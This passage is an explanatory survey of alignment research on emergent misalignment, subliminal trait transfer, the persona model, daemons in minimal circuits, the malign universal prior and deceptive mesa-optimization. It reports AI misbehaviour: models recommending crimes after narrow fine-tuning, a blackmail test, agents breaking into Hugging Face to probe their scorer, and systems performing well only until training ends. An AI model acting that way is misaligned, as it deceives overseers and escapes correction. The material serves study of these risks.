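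Cammarata's findings depend heavily on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who led the study of the network that adds modulo 113, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose and that several of his examples still mix unrelated things. A label like "pointed things" may also fit only a neuron's strongest responses, as "animal" did for the image classifier's dimension. Cammarata calls his audit preliminary, and the accompanying technical paper has not yet appeared.

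Nanda's other objection is that even if every neuron had a clear label, neurons could combine in ways their labels don't explain. In a joking example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. The chess program Leela actually combined clearly labelled features in a way that made no sense to a player.

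Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons give as sparse a description of its activity as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers can therefore trace a computation through neurons without first training an extra network. But a description that uses few neurons is not necessarily understandable, so the finding is stronger independent support for Cammarata's choice to study neurons than for his estimate of how much is readable.

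If his result holds up, xeno-representations in single neurons would seem to be rare, but there could still be ones spread over many neurons, which Pierucci and colleagues also consider. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as suggesting that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

### What survives translation into English

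Natural language autoencoders, the paired networks that Denamganaï tested, offer a way to put a number on how much of a model's activity words can carry. Neuronpedia (2026), an online platform for exploring the insides of models, credits the method to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues. Whatever the second network rebuilds correctly from the first one's English description must have come through the text or from what it already knew about such activity. A common way to score a reconstruction is

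1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the original activity, ĥ is the rebuilt activity, h̄ is the average activity, and the sums run over many examples. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Such descriptions can express things that the Jacobian lens can't, including phrases and relations between concepts. They also take far more computation to produce, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that they may contain claims with no basis in the activity. A good score doesn't rule this out, as Denamganaï's results showed. The two networks might also come to use odd wordings as a private code that carries the information but that people can't read. A poor score is just as ambiguous, because the describing network may be bad at describing.

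The score also gives all variation equal weight. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers. The first is 10 or −10, depending on the topic, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on whether the situation looks staged. A description that gives only the topic loses 1/101 of the variation and scores 0.99. Yet in the blackmail test, a small part of Claude's activity that registered the staging made the difference between no blackmail attempts and 13.

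A stricter test would put the rebuilt activity back into the model and check whether the model still behaves the same way. If its behaviour changed no matter how long and careful the description was, the activity that the description missed would be a good place to look for a xeno-representation.

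## Misalignment from narrow or meaningless training data

A harmful disposition could exist in internal activity that nobody can put into words, where it would be hard to find. But researchers can control what a model is trained on and test whether it becomes harmful. In some experiments, models trained only to write insecure code began to give malicious answers about other subjects. In others, training on lists of numbers in which a person would find nothing wrong made models misaligned.

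### Insecure code

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each with an answer that contained a security hole. Betley and colleagues had adapted them from the study by Hubinger and colleagues, whose models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. After this training, GPT-4o praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The team called this emergent misalignment.

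How often the misalignment appears depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% were on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code presented as material for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Both models had learned to write nearly the same code, so the code alone can't explain the difference. The classroom framing changed what the code implied about the intentions of whoever wrote it.

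Suppose a model is predicting a programmer's answers, and gives a 99% probability that the programmer is careful and 1% that the programmer is malicious. A careful programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of programs and a malicious one in 50%. After one insecure program, the probability that the programmer is malicious rises to 34%, and after two it is 96%. But if the request asks for insecure code for a class, both kinds of programmer would supply it, so the examples don't help distinguish them. Training strengthens whatever makes the examples more probable, though it doesn't literally carry out this calculation. A malicious character would make unrequested insecure code more probable, and would also give harmful answers about other things.

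### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a character inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first found that the problem extends beyond code. They fine-tuned the model on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, with a separate set of 6,000 examples for each. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the matching sets of correct answers did. When a user asked the model trained on wrong car advice for ten quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned in much the same way, so the fine-tuning can't have worked only by undoing safety training.

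The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to break down the model's activity into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features that seemed to have increased the most during fine-tuning and tested them by intervention. Ten stood out because adding them made the original model misaligned and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's rules by giving it a role to play. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. The original GPT-4o answered like a comic villain when they added the feature, and the misaligned models gave far fewer misaligned answers when they subtracted it. Several of the other nine features involved sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

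The name "toxic persona" is supported by more than the examples that activate the feature most strongly, because adding the feature to GPT-4o produced the behaviour the name suggests. But no fine-tuned model's behaviour exactly matched the effect of any single feature. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but not state more falsehoods, while adding one of the sarcasm features did lead to falsehoods. The misalignment therefore seems to come from a mixture of characters, all of them types that people know from books and the internet.

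Training by reward gave further evidence that the model already had these characters. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, by scoring each answer and giving wrong ones higher scores. This caused broad misalignment, even though a score contains far less information than a complete written answer. So little information seems unlikely to have created a malicious character from nothing. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a role such as a "bad boy" persona.

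The feature could also give early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although tests of the model's answers still found no misalignment. The answers became misaligned once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The misalignment is also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1% in the model trained on insecure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well.

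### Does the character come first?

Nadaf looked for the character in a model that nobody had fine-tuned to misbehave, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for features after they knew which models had become misaligned. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, with an instruction that described the speaker once as dangerously reckless and once as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in internal activity reflected which speaker the instruction described. He did this for four unrelated subjects, and the differences lay along similar directions in all of them.

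When he deleted these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Deleting the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the original directions to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Deletion also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so there was no learned behaviour to spread. This weakens the deletion result but not the addition result.

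Nadaf's experiment fits less well with the idea that the writer's intentions make the difference. His model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the version framed as being for a class, so the harmless framing did not reduce misalignment. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of harmful and harmless answers, did show a small difference in the expected direction at the first training step. But a step on ordinary friendly chat moved this measure further towards harmful answers than a step on insecure code did. Nadaf tested only one model of moderate size, and GPT-4o may learn finer distinctions from the same examples.

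Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found signs that the outcome depends on what a model contains before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they used the activity that a question produced in the original model to partly predict how misaligned the answer would be after fine-tuning. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, for any two subjects, the amount of bad behaviour learned on one and the amount that appears on the other follow roughly the same line across model families and sizes, after a standard transformation. Adjusting the usual training settings generally couldn't reduce the spread to other subjects without also reducing what the model learned.

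Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on bad answers about medicine, finance or sport, in one of four tasks such as giving advice or summarising. Misalignment did not spread evenly, however. It spread more readily to the same task on a new subject than to a new task on the same subject. This may be partly because some requests give a model more opportunity for plausible harmful answers, as a question about a risky investment does compared with a request to summarise a passage of mathematics.

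Askin and colleagues also tested whether behaviour spreads only when the answers a model is fine-tuned on are bad in a human sense. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which each input stood for a series of steps. One task was to give the last step, and the alternative answer was the first step. They trained the model to prefer one of the two answers everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the alternative for a single task and subject. It began to give the alternative on other subjects too, and to a lesser extent on other tasks. Neither answer is morally bad, and the data contain no bad characters. So a human concept explains which behaviour spread in GPT-4o, but it may not explain why fine-tuning on a narrow task makes behaviour spread.

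### Traits in lists of numbers

A programmer could see what was wrong with the insecure code, but in July 2025 Cloud and colleagues described models picking up traits from data that contained no visible sign of them. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the lists. The student also showed a preference for owls. Students trained on the numbers, code or written reasoning of a misaligned teacher likewise became misaligned. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found that it worked mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

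A theorem about a single training step explains why a shared start would help. Take a tiny network with two weights, a and b, and two outputs. Near its starting weights, its number output changes by

Δn = Δa + 2Δb

and its trait output by

Δt = 3Δa − Δb

To strengthen the trait, training moves the weights in the direction that raises the trait output fastest, which is (3, −1). Suppose the teacher's weights move by a tenth of that, so a rises by 0.3 and b falls by 0.1. Its trait output rises by 1. Its number output also rises, by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, although training targeted only the trait output.

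The student starts with the same weights and learns only to copy the teacher's number output, which means raising its own by 0.1. The fastest way to do this is to move the weights in the direction (1, 2), raising a by 0.02 and b by 0.04. This also raises the student's trait output by 3 × 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.02, so the student acquires a little of the trait by copying numbers.

The trait couldn't have moved the other way. Let gₙ and gₜ be the directions that raise the number output and the trait output fastest, and let α and η be the sizes of the teacher's and the student's steps. The teacher's step changes its number output by α(gₙ · gₜ). The student follows this change, and its trait output changes by

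αη(gₙ · gₜ)²

The square in the formula is never negative. If strengthening the trait had lowered the teacher's number output, the student would have learned to lower its own, and the two minus signs would have cancelled, so the student's trait would still have strengthened. With α = 0.1, η = 0.2 and gₙ · gₜ = 1, the formula gives the 0.02 from the example.

A student with different starting weights has no such guarantee. If its trait output changed by Δa − 3Δb, copying the same numbers would lower the trait by 0.1. Reading the numbers doesn't reveal the trait for the same reason. A slightly higher number output goes with the trait only in a network whose weights connect the two in this way, and a reader doesn't have those weights. The theorem applies to any trait, including love of owls, a wish to harm people or a quirk nobody would notice.

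Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive the general version in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Their example is a classifier of handwritten digits with some extra outputs that stand for nothing. A teacher network learns to recognise digits, and a student network learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs for images of random noise. The student then recognises digits much better than chance, without having trained on any. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a similar network with ten outputs for digits and three extra ones, and attributes the effect to the starting weights that the teacher and student share rather than to information about digits in the three extra outputs.

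The theorem covers one small step for each network. Real training takes thousands of steps, during which the two networks drift apart and the square no longer holds exactly, although Li and colleagues argue that part of it still does. The guaranteed change can also be zero. So the theorem helps explain subliminal learning, but it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be in a language model.

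### How the numbers carry a preference

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a language model's internal activity by roughly the same amount in the same direction whatever the prompt. This shift, called a steering vector, affects answers about animals in a way people can understand. It also slightly changes which numbers the model chooses, in ways that mean nothing to us. A student model that learns to reproduce those changes ends up with nearly the same vector, and therefore with the preference for cats.

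Interventions support this. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activity but left the instruction in place, students trained on its numbers hardly acquired the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. For four animals, including raccoons and giraffes, adding the animal's vector did not make the model prefer that animal, and students didn't learn the preference from numbers either.

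The researchers also gave teachers random vectors with no meaning. Students copied these too but acquired no recognisable trait, so copying evidently doesn't depend on meaning. Whether the copied shift amounts to a trait depends on what that direction already does in the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) fits with this, since meaningless numbers changed students in ways organised by familiar concepts. Numbers from a teacher with a favourite colour often raised the student's preference for related colours as well, sometimes by more than for the teacher's favourite.

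Later results have weakened the claim that teacher and student must share a starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small language models called Pythia, which exist in several versions. Some versions began with the same random weights before they had read any text, and some read the same text in the same order. The researchers gave teachers a favourite animal and measured how much more probable that animal became in students' answers. They compared the students with others that had learned from an unmodified model's numbers:

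| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison run | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random weights, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random weights, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The teacher and student don't have to share a starting point, then, but transfer is much stronger when they do. The largest effects between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student had become worse at language in general. These students learned preferences for animals, trees and colours, so the experiment doesn't show whether misalignment would pass between unrelated models in the same way.

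Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal lies in how often each number comes first in a teacher's lists. They made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, and these kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Comparing the counts with those from an ordinary model might therefore show that the teacher was unusual, but not that the unusual trait was a preference for elephants. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling the numbers across lists sharply reduced the effect in larger models, so the signal there seems to depend more on the order of the numbers.

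*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering a faint signal from noise, and reports that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples. Accidental transfer is therefore less likely with a small data set, but companies often train one model to imitate another on a large scale. Askin and colleagues tested a common method in which the student writes its own text and the misaligned teacher supplies only a probability for each word. Misalignment passed to the student more strongly than when the student trained on text written by the teacher. Inspecting the text would be of little use with this method, since the student wrote it.

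### A familiar trait by an unfamiliar route

In emergent misalignment, the model develops a disposition it didn't show before. A human idea links the data to that disposition: someone who does one bad thing may well do others. A thoughtful person who read the insecure code might have predicted the result, at least in hindsight. In subliminal learning, nobody could predict the result from the data alone, but the student picks up a disposition the teacher already had. The teacher got it by ordinary means, such as an instruction or a set of harmful answers.

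Misalignment can pass from a teacher model to a student through arbitrary computation, meaning a method unrelated to human concepts, but these experiments don't show it arising that way. The random vectors come closest to a test, and they produced nothing that anyone recognised as a trait. But Blank and colleagues tried only a few, so random vectors could still cause harmful shifts in rare cases. Developers can catch bad advice by reading a data set, but they can't tell from reading it whether the teacher was misaligned. Askin and colleagues found that the teacher largely determined which tasks the misalignment affected, while the data determined how much of it the student acquired. Aligned training data on almost any subject, or an aligned teacher, restored the student's good behaviour.

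### Is the assistant a character or a mask?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, Anthropic) offers a general account of such results. A language model first learns to predict text, which requires imitating all sorts of people and fictional characters. Further training, called post-training, then makes it answer as one character, the Assistant. On this view, a training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so to predict the effect of rewarding an answer, a developer should ask what sort of character would give it.

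This explains why training on insecure code written for a class does less harm than training on insecure code that nobody asked for. Developers can therefore prevent the broad misalignment by adding a request for insecure code to the training prompts. The account also fits an odd result with Claude Opus 4. When researchers began its reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but making them is the standard example of an AI's goal in stories about AI takeover.

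Subliminal learning is harder to explain on this account, because a person can't tell what sort of character would write a certain list of numbers. The account can still hold if what counts as evidence depends on the model's own statistics, since the numbers do differ slightly depending on the character that writes them. But then developers can't always rely on their own sense of what an example implies, and much of the account's appeal was that they could.

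The rival view, named after the shoggoth, a monster in horror fiction, holds that the underlying network has its own aims and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part, so it could distort the part or drop it. The view doesn't require these aims to be random or to resemble those of any human character. At the other extreme, Marks and colleagues compare the network to an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own.

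There are also views in between. Suppose a model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Alice except when those Olympics come up, and then answer as Bob. Neither character lies, because Alice never gets the question and Bob doesn't know the answer. But the system as a whole misleads its users, and a study of either character would not find the deception.

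The network mostly shows no aims of its own when it isn't playing the Assistant, which suggests that it has no strong ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file, as a model without post-training might. But there are exceptions. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message to continue, not answer. The message promised a harmless task about dice if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while over many such tests the same model before post-training gave each side about 50%.

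Claude's preferences therefore affect more than what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues point out that both sides can explain this: the network may have acquired the preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes. Most of the network's features existed before post-training, and in one study fewer than 1% were new, which supports the persona account. This evidence is inconclusive, though, because the old features may also be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would tend to find them more often.

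Better evidence for the shoggoth would be an aim that persisted whichever character the model played, that no character in its training text would have, and that remained after an intervention on the model's features for characters. Such an aim might be hard to find if it stayed outside the J-space, in activity that Claude isn't ready to put into words. The persona account predicts instead that dangerous behaviour will have recognisable motives, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. OpenAI's agents seemed to have a recognisable motive when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked.

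The answer may also change with training. AlphaZero learned to pursue a goal without human characters to imitate, so a system can pursue goals without a persona. Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse the characters they already have as long as training rewards things a helpful, knowledgeable person might say. They are less sure about models that learn to run factories from sensor readings, or about post-training on a far larger scale. Companies scaled up post-training considerably in 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that the persona account became worse at predicting what assistants do.

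## Whether searching over programs can select a harmful one

The harmful dispositions in these experiments came from sources such as the villains in a model's training text or a teacher that was already misaligned. Some researchers worry that such dispositions could also arise without either. Training keeps whatever computation gives good outputs, and a program might give good outputs because they happen to serve an aim of its own. "Arbitrary computation" here means a program found by searching all programs for one that fits the data. The case for this worry is mostly theoretical, and it is strongest for searches that nobody could run.

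### Daemons in small circuits

In 2018, Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could be a daemon. A circuit here is a loop-free network of simple gates that combine bits, and its size is the number of gates. A daemon is an agent that does the task well for now but has different aims.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task would be safe, because a daemon seems to need extra gates. Suppose a circuit uses 900 gates to predict the weather and another 100 to check whether predicting well still serves its aims. As long as the answer is always yes, the 900 gates alone would predict equally well, so the 1,000-gate circuit can't be the smallest. The smaller circuit also lacks the gates that could make it stop predicting well.

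This argument is hard to turn into a proof. Nobody has a precise definition of a daemon, and the two parts of the circuit could be tangled together. Someone could scramble the circuit cryptographically, so that no practical procedure could extract the 900 useful gates. A proof would therefore have to show that the smaller circuit exists without providing a way to find it.

The argument also covers only some daemons. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people want things like tasty food and friends, which used to lead to descendants. Christiano calls an agent like this an upstream daemon, because it wants something that brings about good performance. A downstream daemon wants something that good performance helps it get, such as remaining in use. The smallest circuit could leave out a downstream daemon's reasoning about whether to perform well. It might still contain an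 upstream daemon, since wanting food takes less computation than working out how each meal affects one's number of descendants.

Christiano thought upstream daemons were more likely than downstream ones, but easier to deal with. Developers can test a system in a wider range of situations and look for ones where pursuing its aims doesn't accomplish the task. A downstream daemon has a reason to pass those tests too, and would wait for a chance to misbehave unnoticed.

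### Tasks that require an agent or a learner

The smallest circuit that performs a task can contain an adversary if the task itself involves one. Suppose developers train a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. To predict them well, the circuit may have to reproduce the opponent's reasoning, including its wish to win. If the opponent knows that later games will be different, it can play the training games in a style it plans to abandon. Christiano accepted that any theorem would have to exclude tasks with agents built into them, though nobody has said exactly which tasks those are.

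Evan Hubinger proposed a counterexample without a built-in adversary in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), using tasks that are easiest to solve by learning. Suppose a circuit must sort pictures into categories after seeing some labelled examples, for any of 10,000 different sets of categories. If a ready-made sorter needs 1,000 gates, storing one for every set needs ten million. A circuit that learns each set from the examples might need only a million, so the smallest circuit would be one that learns.

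This learner searches for a second program and then runs it. The second program need not be small, and requiring the smallest one could make the search take more computation. If the search favours programs with short descriptions, and some of those are daemons, the smallest circuit may run a daemon even though it has no wasted gates.

The formal argument assumes a set of tasks where the smallest circuit that reaches some average score works by learning, and where it learns a deceptive program on one of the tasks. These tasks can be combined into one large task that starts by picking one of them at random. The average score stays the same, so the same circuit is still the smallest, and it still behaves deceptively when the task that led to deception is picked. One commenter pointed out that this proof works for any property, not just deception. The controversial part is therefore the assumption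 that such a set of tasks exists.

Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would learn at all. The commenter argued that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write a good image classifier directly, but nobody has to know how to write the smallest circuit, so it could have good rules built in. Hubinger replied that some sets of tasks are too large for this. For example, a circuit that must find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve can hardly do better than a general method for going downhill. He also thinks his counterexample could apply in many realistic settings, since it only requires tasks varied enough to involve some learning.

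Christiano found the argument reasonably convincing, but thought that the search for small circuits might still be safe. In Hubinger's example, the danger comes from the learner's own, less careful search. If searching for small circuits is safe, developers could try to make the learner search that way too. For example, the learner might have to justify a long-range forecast to a person. If it says the forecast comes from a program that did well on past data, the person can ask what a program found by the safe search would predict, and trust that prediction more when the two disagree. Christiano said it was unclear whether this would work through repeated layers of learning, but he didn't want to give up on penalising computation because of one counterexample.

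### The universal prior

Christiano was already convinced that daemons are a problem for a different kind of search, one that looks for short programs and ignores how long they run. The universal prior, proposed by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, uses every possible program to make predictions. It gives a string of digits x the weight

P(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over all programs p that print x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose only two programs fit the digits 0101, one of 10 bits that prints 0 next and one of 12 bits that prints 1. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 80%.

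In 2016, Christiano argued that much of the weight might go to programs that contain agents. Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). He starts by noting that the shortest program for a job may do it in a roundabout way. In a programming language where every character outside quotation marks has to be typed ten times, the shortest way to write a long program is to put an ordinary program in quotation marks and add a short command to run it. This shortcut would bypass any safety features the awkward language had.

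A whole universe could be a detour of this kind. In the Game of Life, a mathematical model, each cell on a grid switches on or off according to a simple rule about its neighbours. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000, could specify the rule, a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent beings, and a place to read off the output. He thinks it would take at least a million bytes to specify the situation of someone using the universal prior to make an important decision. A program that predicts such a person's observations has to be long anyway, so including a universe with its own inhabitants might add little to its length.

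These beings might work out that their universe has simple laws and therefore carries weight in the prior. They could guess where the output is read, or try several likely places, and send out the data that another civilisation is trying to predict. After a long run of correct predictions, they could send a false one when that civilisation faced an important decision, perhaps to try to get it to build a machine that serves their values.

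They would have to guess whose data to imitate, but they could ignore worlds where they have nothing to gain. Xu suggests they would care about only one in a million to one in a billion of the worlds that might use such a prior, and about one in a thousand of the decisions made there. Concentrating on those decisions would raise their program's weight by a factor of a billion to a trillion, as much as shortening it by 30 to 40 bits.

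A program that predicts well and then turns harmful need not be longer than one that keeps predicting well. It often is longer when its code specifies the change, as the remainder program's code specifies the number 113. But here the code specifies only a universe, and the beings in it decide when to change their output.

### Would anyone bother?

The beings would have to simulate other universes in enough detail to learn who uses the universal prior and how. The prior doesn't penalise long computations, but running them would use resources the beings could otherwise use for things they value. Xu replies that they would do most of this work only once and could then influence many universes, and that some civilisations may have vast amounts of spare computing power.

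Different beings may also want opposite things, in which case their influence could cancel out, and they might realise this and not try. Xu thinks the simplest universe whose inhabitants care about a given decision could outweigh the rest. If a hundred universes had equal weight, the beings in each could act with a probability of 1% to avoid wasting effort. But if everyone distrusted the universal prior and refused to use it, the beings would gain nothing by manipulating it.

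In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter object that a program has no need to simulate the beings' universe. On Christiano's account, the beings pick an important world that they could exploit and broadcast data from it. A program could instead pick from the same set of worlds directly. Both programs then need the same further information to specify which world and which place in it the data come from. If the direct program is 50 bits shorter, it has about a million billion times the weight of the other. Cohen and Hutter add that if simulating the beings really were the simpler explanation, we should also believe that hidden beings are feeding us everything we see.

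Christiano answers that a program describing the right set of worlds directly could be long, whereas a simple universe can produce beings who work out that set for themselves. So the dispute is about which description is shorter, and nobody can calculate that. Xu's figures don't settle it, because they are guesses about how little information it takes to produce intelligent life.

Nobody can run the universal prior, since that would mean running every program, including those that never stop. But a reviewer of Xu's essay argued that the danger isn't limited to the universal prior. Any powerful system that prefers simple explanations and looks for the best explanation of its own observations might conclude that it is in a simulation, and then predict whatever the simulators would show it next. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* makes the same case without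 the universal prior, but concedes that the problem is unlikely to have practical consequences soon.

A more practical alternative is the speed prior, which also penalises running time. It adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, so a run of a billion steps adds about 30 bits. This would reduce the weight of a program that must run until life evolves, but perhaps not enough. Xu also cites Hubinger's argument that a fast program may still search for and run a second program that nobody has checked.

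### Learned optimizers

Training a neural network is also a search, though a much narrower one. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a learned optimizer, a system that itself searches for actions that serve some aim, and how that aim might differ from the one used in training. They called this kind of learned optimization mesa-optimization. Hubinger explained in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta" because the learned optimizer is one level below the optimizer that trains it.

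AlphaZero's search doesn't count as learned optimization because programmers wrote it, but if its network had learned to compare lines of play internally, that would. The definition is less clear than this example suggests, and Hubinger told the AXRP podcast that optimization is notoriously hard to define.

A system's aim can differ from the intended one without deceit. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. The agent may have learned a habit rather than a way to search for plans, so it is not clearly a learned optimizer. But "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward throughout training, as with an upstream daemon.

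Deceptive alignment corresponds to a downstream daemon. A system whose aim differs from the training objective understands that training will change it if it performs badly, so it performs well until training ends. This requires an aim that extends beyond training, some knowledge of how training works and a way to tell when training has ended.

### Are the aims random?

If a system is capable enough to do this, one argument goes, its aims will be random. A system that wants paperclips and a system that wants to help people would both earn as much reward as they could in training, to avoid being changed. Let R be the reward, c the system's capability and g its aim. If every aim leads to the same behaviour in training, R depends only on c, and

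∂R/∂g = 0

Training can then make the system more capable but has no reason to prefer one aim to another.

However, this doesn't show that the aim is random. If changing the aim doesn't affect the reward, the reward won't cause training to change it, and the system could keep whatever aim it had when it became capable of deception. Supporters answer that training keeps rebuilding the network, so the aim may come to be stored in a different form and drift. Training did replace one method with another in the network that adds modulo 113, but both methods served the same task, and the change happened because weight decay favoured the second.

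Chance seems to have determined which reply to the Ruy Lopez each of the four AlphaZero networks preferred, but all four chose one of the two that experts consider good. Similarly, training could leave an AI's aim to chance within a narrow range, without making every possible aim equally likely.

The claim about random aims resembles a more general argument that *counting arguments in ai safety* describes. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that a capable system will probably be deceptive, because there are many more aims that would lead it to deceive its developers than aims they would approve of.

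Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning makes false predictions about ordinary neural networks. It implies that they should fail on new data, since there are far more ways to be wrong about unseen examples than to be right. The network that adds modulo 113 is a counterexample. Its training left 8,938 pairs unseen, with 113 possible answers each. Only one of the roughly 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ ways to answer those pairs is right throughout, yet the network answered nearly all of the pairs correctly.

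Belrose and Pope also object to treating all possibilities as equally likely, because the probabilities then depend on how someone divides them up. The intended aim gets 50% if the only options are that a system has it or doesn't, but 0.1% if it is listed with 999 other aims. They also doubt that a system has an aim stored separately from its behaviour. They think behaviour comes first, and people describe it in terms of goals afterwards.

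Critics of the essay answer that networks do well on new data partly because researchers worked out how to make them do so. The adding network supports this, since it needed weight decay or something similar to stop relying on memorised answers. Researchers could detect the memorisation by testing the network on pairs it hadn't trained on. But a deceptive system would pass such a test, so researchers wouldn't know whether they had found a fix for deception that works as weight decay did for memorisation.

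Belrose and Pope's reply therefore works well against the claim that counting possible aims shows deception is likely. It doesn't show that deception is unlikely, because that would require knowing which aims training favours among those that produce the same behaviour.

### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter think there is good reason to expect that a program trained to imitate people would not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A program that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, and a good imitator would avoid such an obvious error. The argument does not rule out lesser harms, because people lie, steal and write insecure code, and an imitator may do the same.

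Cohen and Hutter then consider whether a deceptive agent could hide inside an imitator. To get through training, the network must contain a part that works out what a person would do. The agent's only job during training is to approve that part's output every time, and they remark that "a rock could do that". The agent's weights would be more useful for improving the imitation, so training should gradually remove the agent or replace it with a fixed "yes". This is similar to Christiano's hope that the smallest circuit would leave out a daemon's unnecessary gates. It also challenges the argument for random aims, because even if no aim earns more reward than another, pursuing any aim takes weights that could be used for something else.

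Cohen and Hutter also question whether the agent would know enough to deceive anyone. To predict well, it only has to understand what happens inside the network until the prediction is finished. A belief that it is running on a computer on Earth, and that its outputs will later affect people, would make its model more complicated without improving its predictions.

Another objection to their view is that an imitator of clever people must be able to make plans, and might carry one out. They reply that a program can compute a plan without acting on it. For example, it can work out which emails would get a factory built without sending any of them.

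They don't call any of this conclusive. Their claim that training would wear the agent away depends on the network's design, and it is harder to make if the same weights serve both the agent and the imitation. The models trained to write insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024 are some reason for caution, because that behaviour survived safety training without helping the models during it. Researchers had deliberately trained the models to do this, so the result is little evidence on whether such behaviour would arise by itself. But it shows that training can leave computation in place for a while even when it doesn't help.

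### What real training selects for

Neural network training differs from both of the idealised searches:

| | Universal prior | Smallest circuit | Neural network training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it considers | Every program | Every circuit that does the task | Weights for one chosen design |
| What it favours | Short programs | Few gates | Low error, often with small weights |
| Limit on computation | None | The number of gates | Mostly set by the design |

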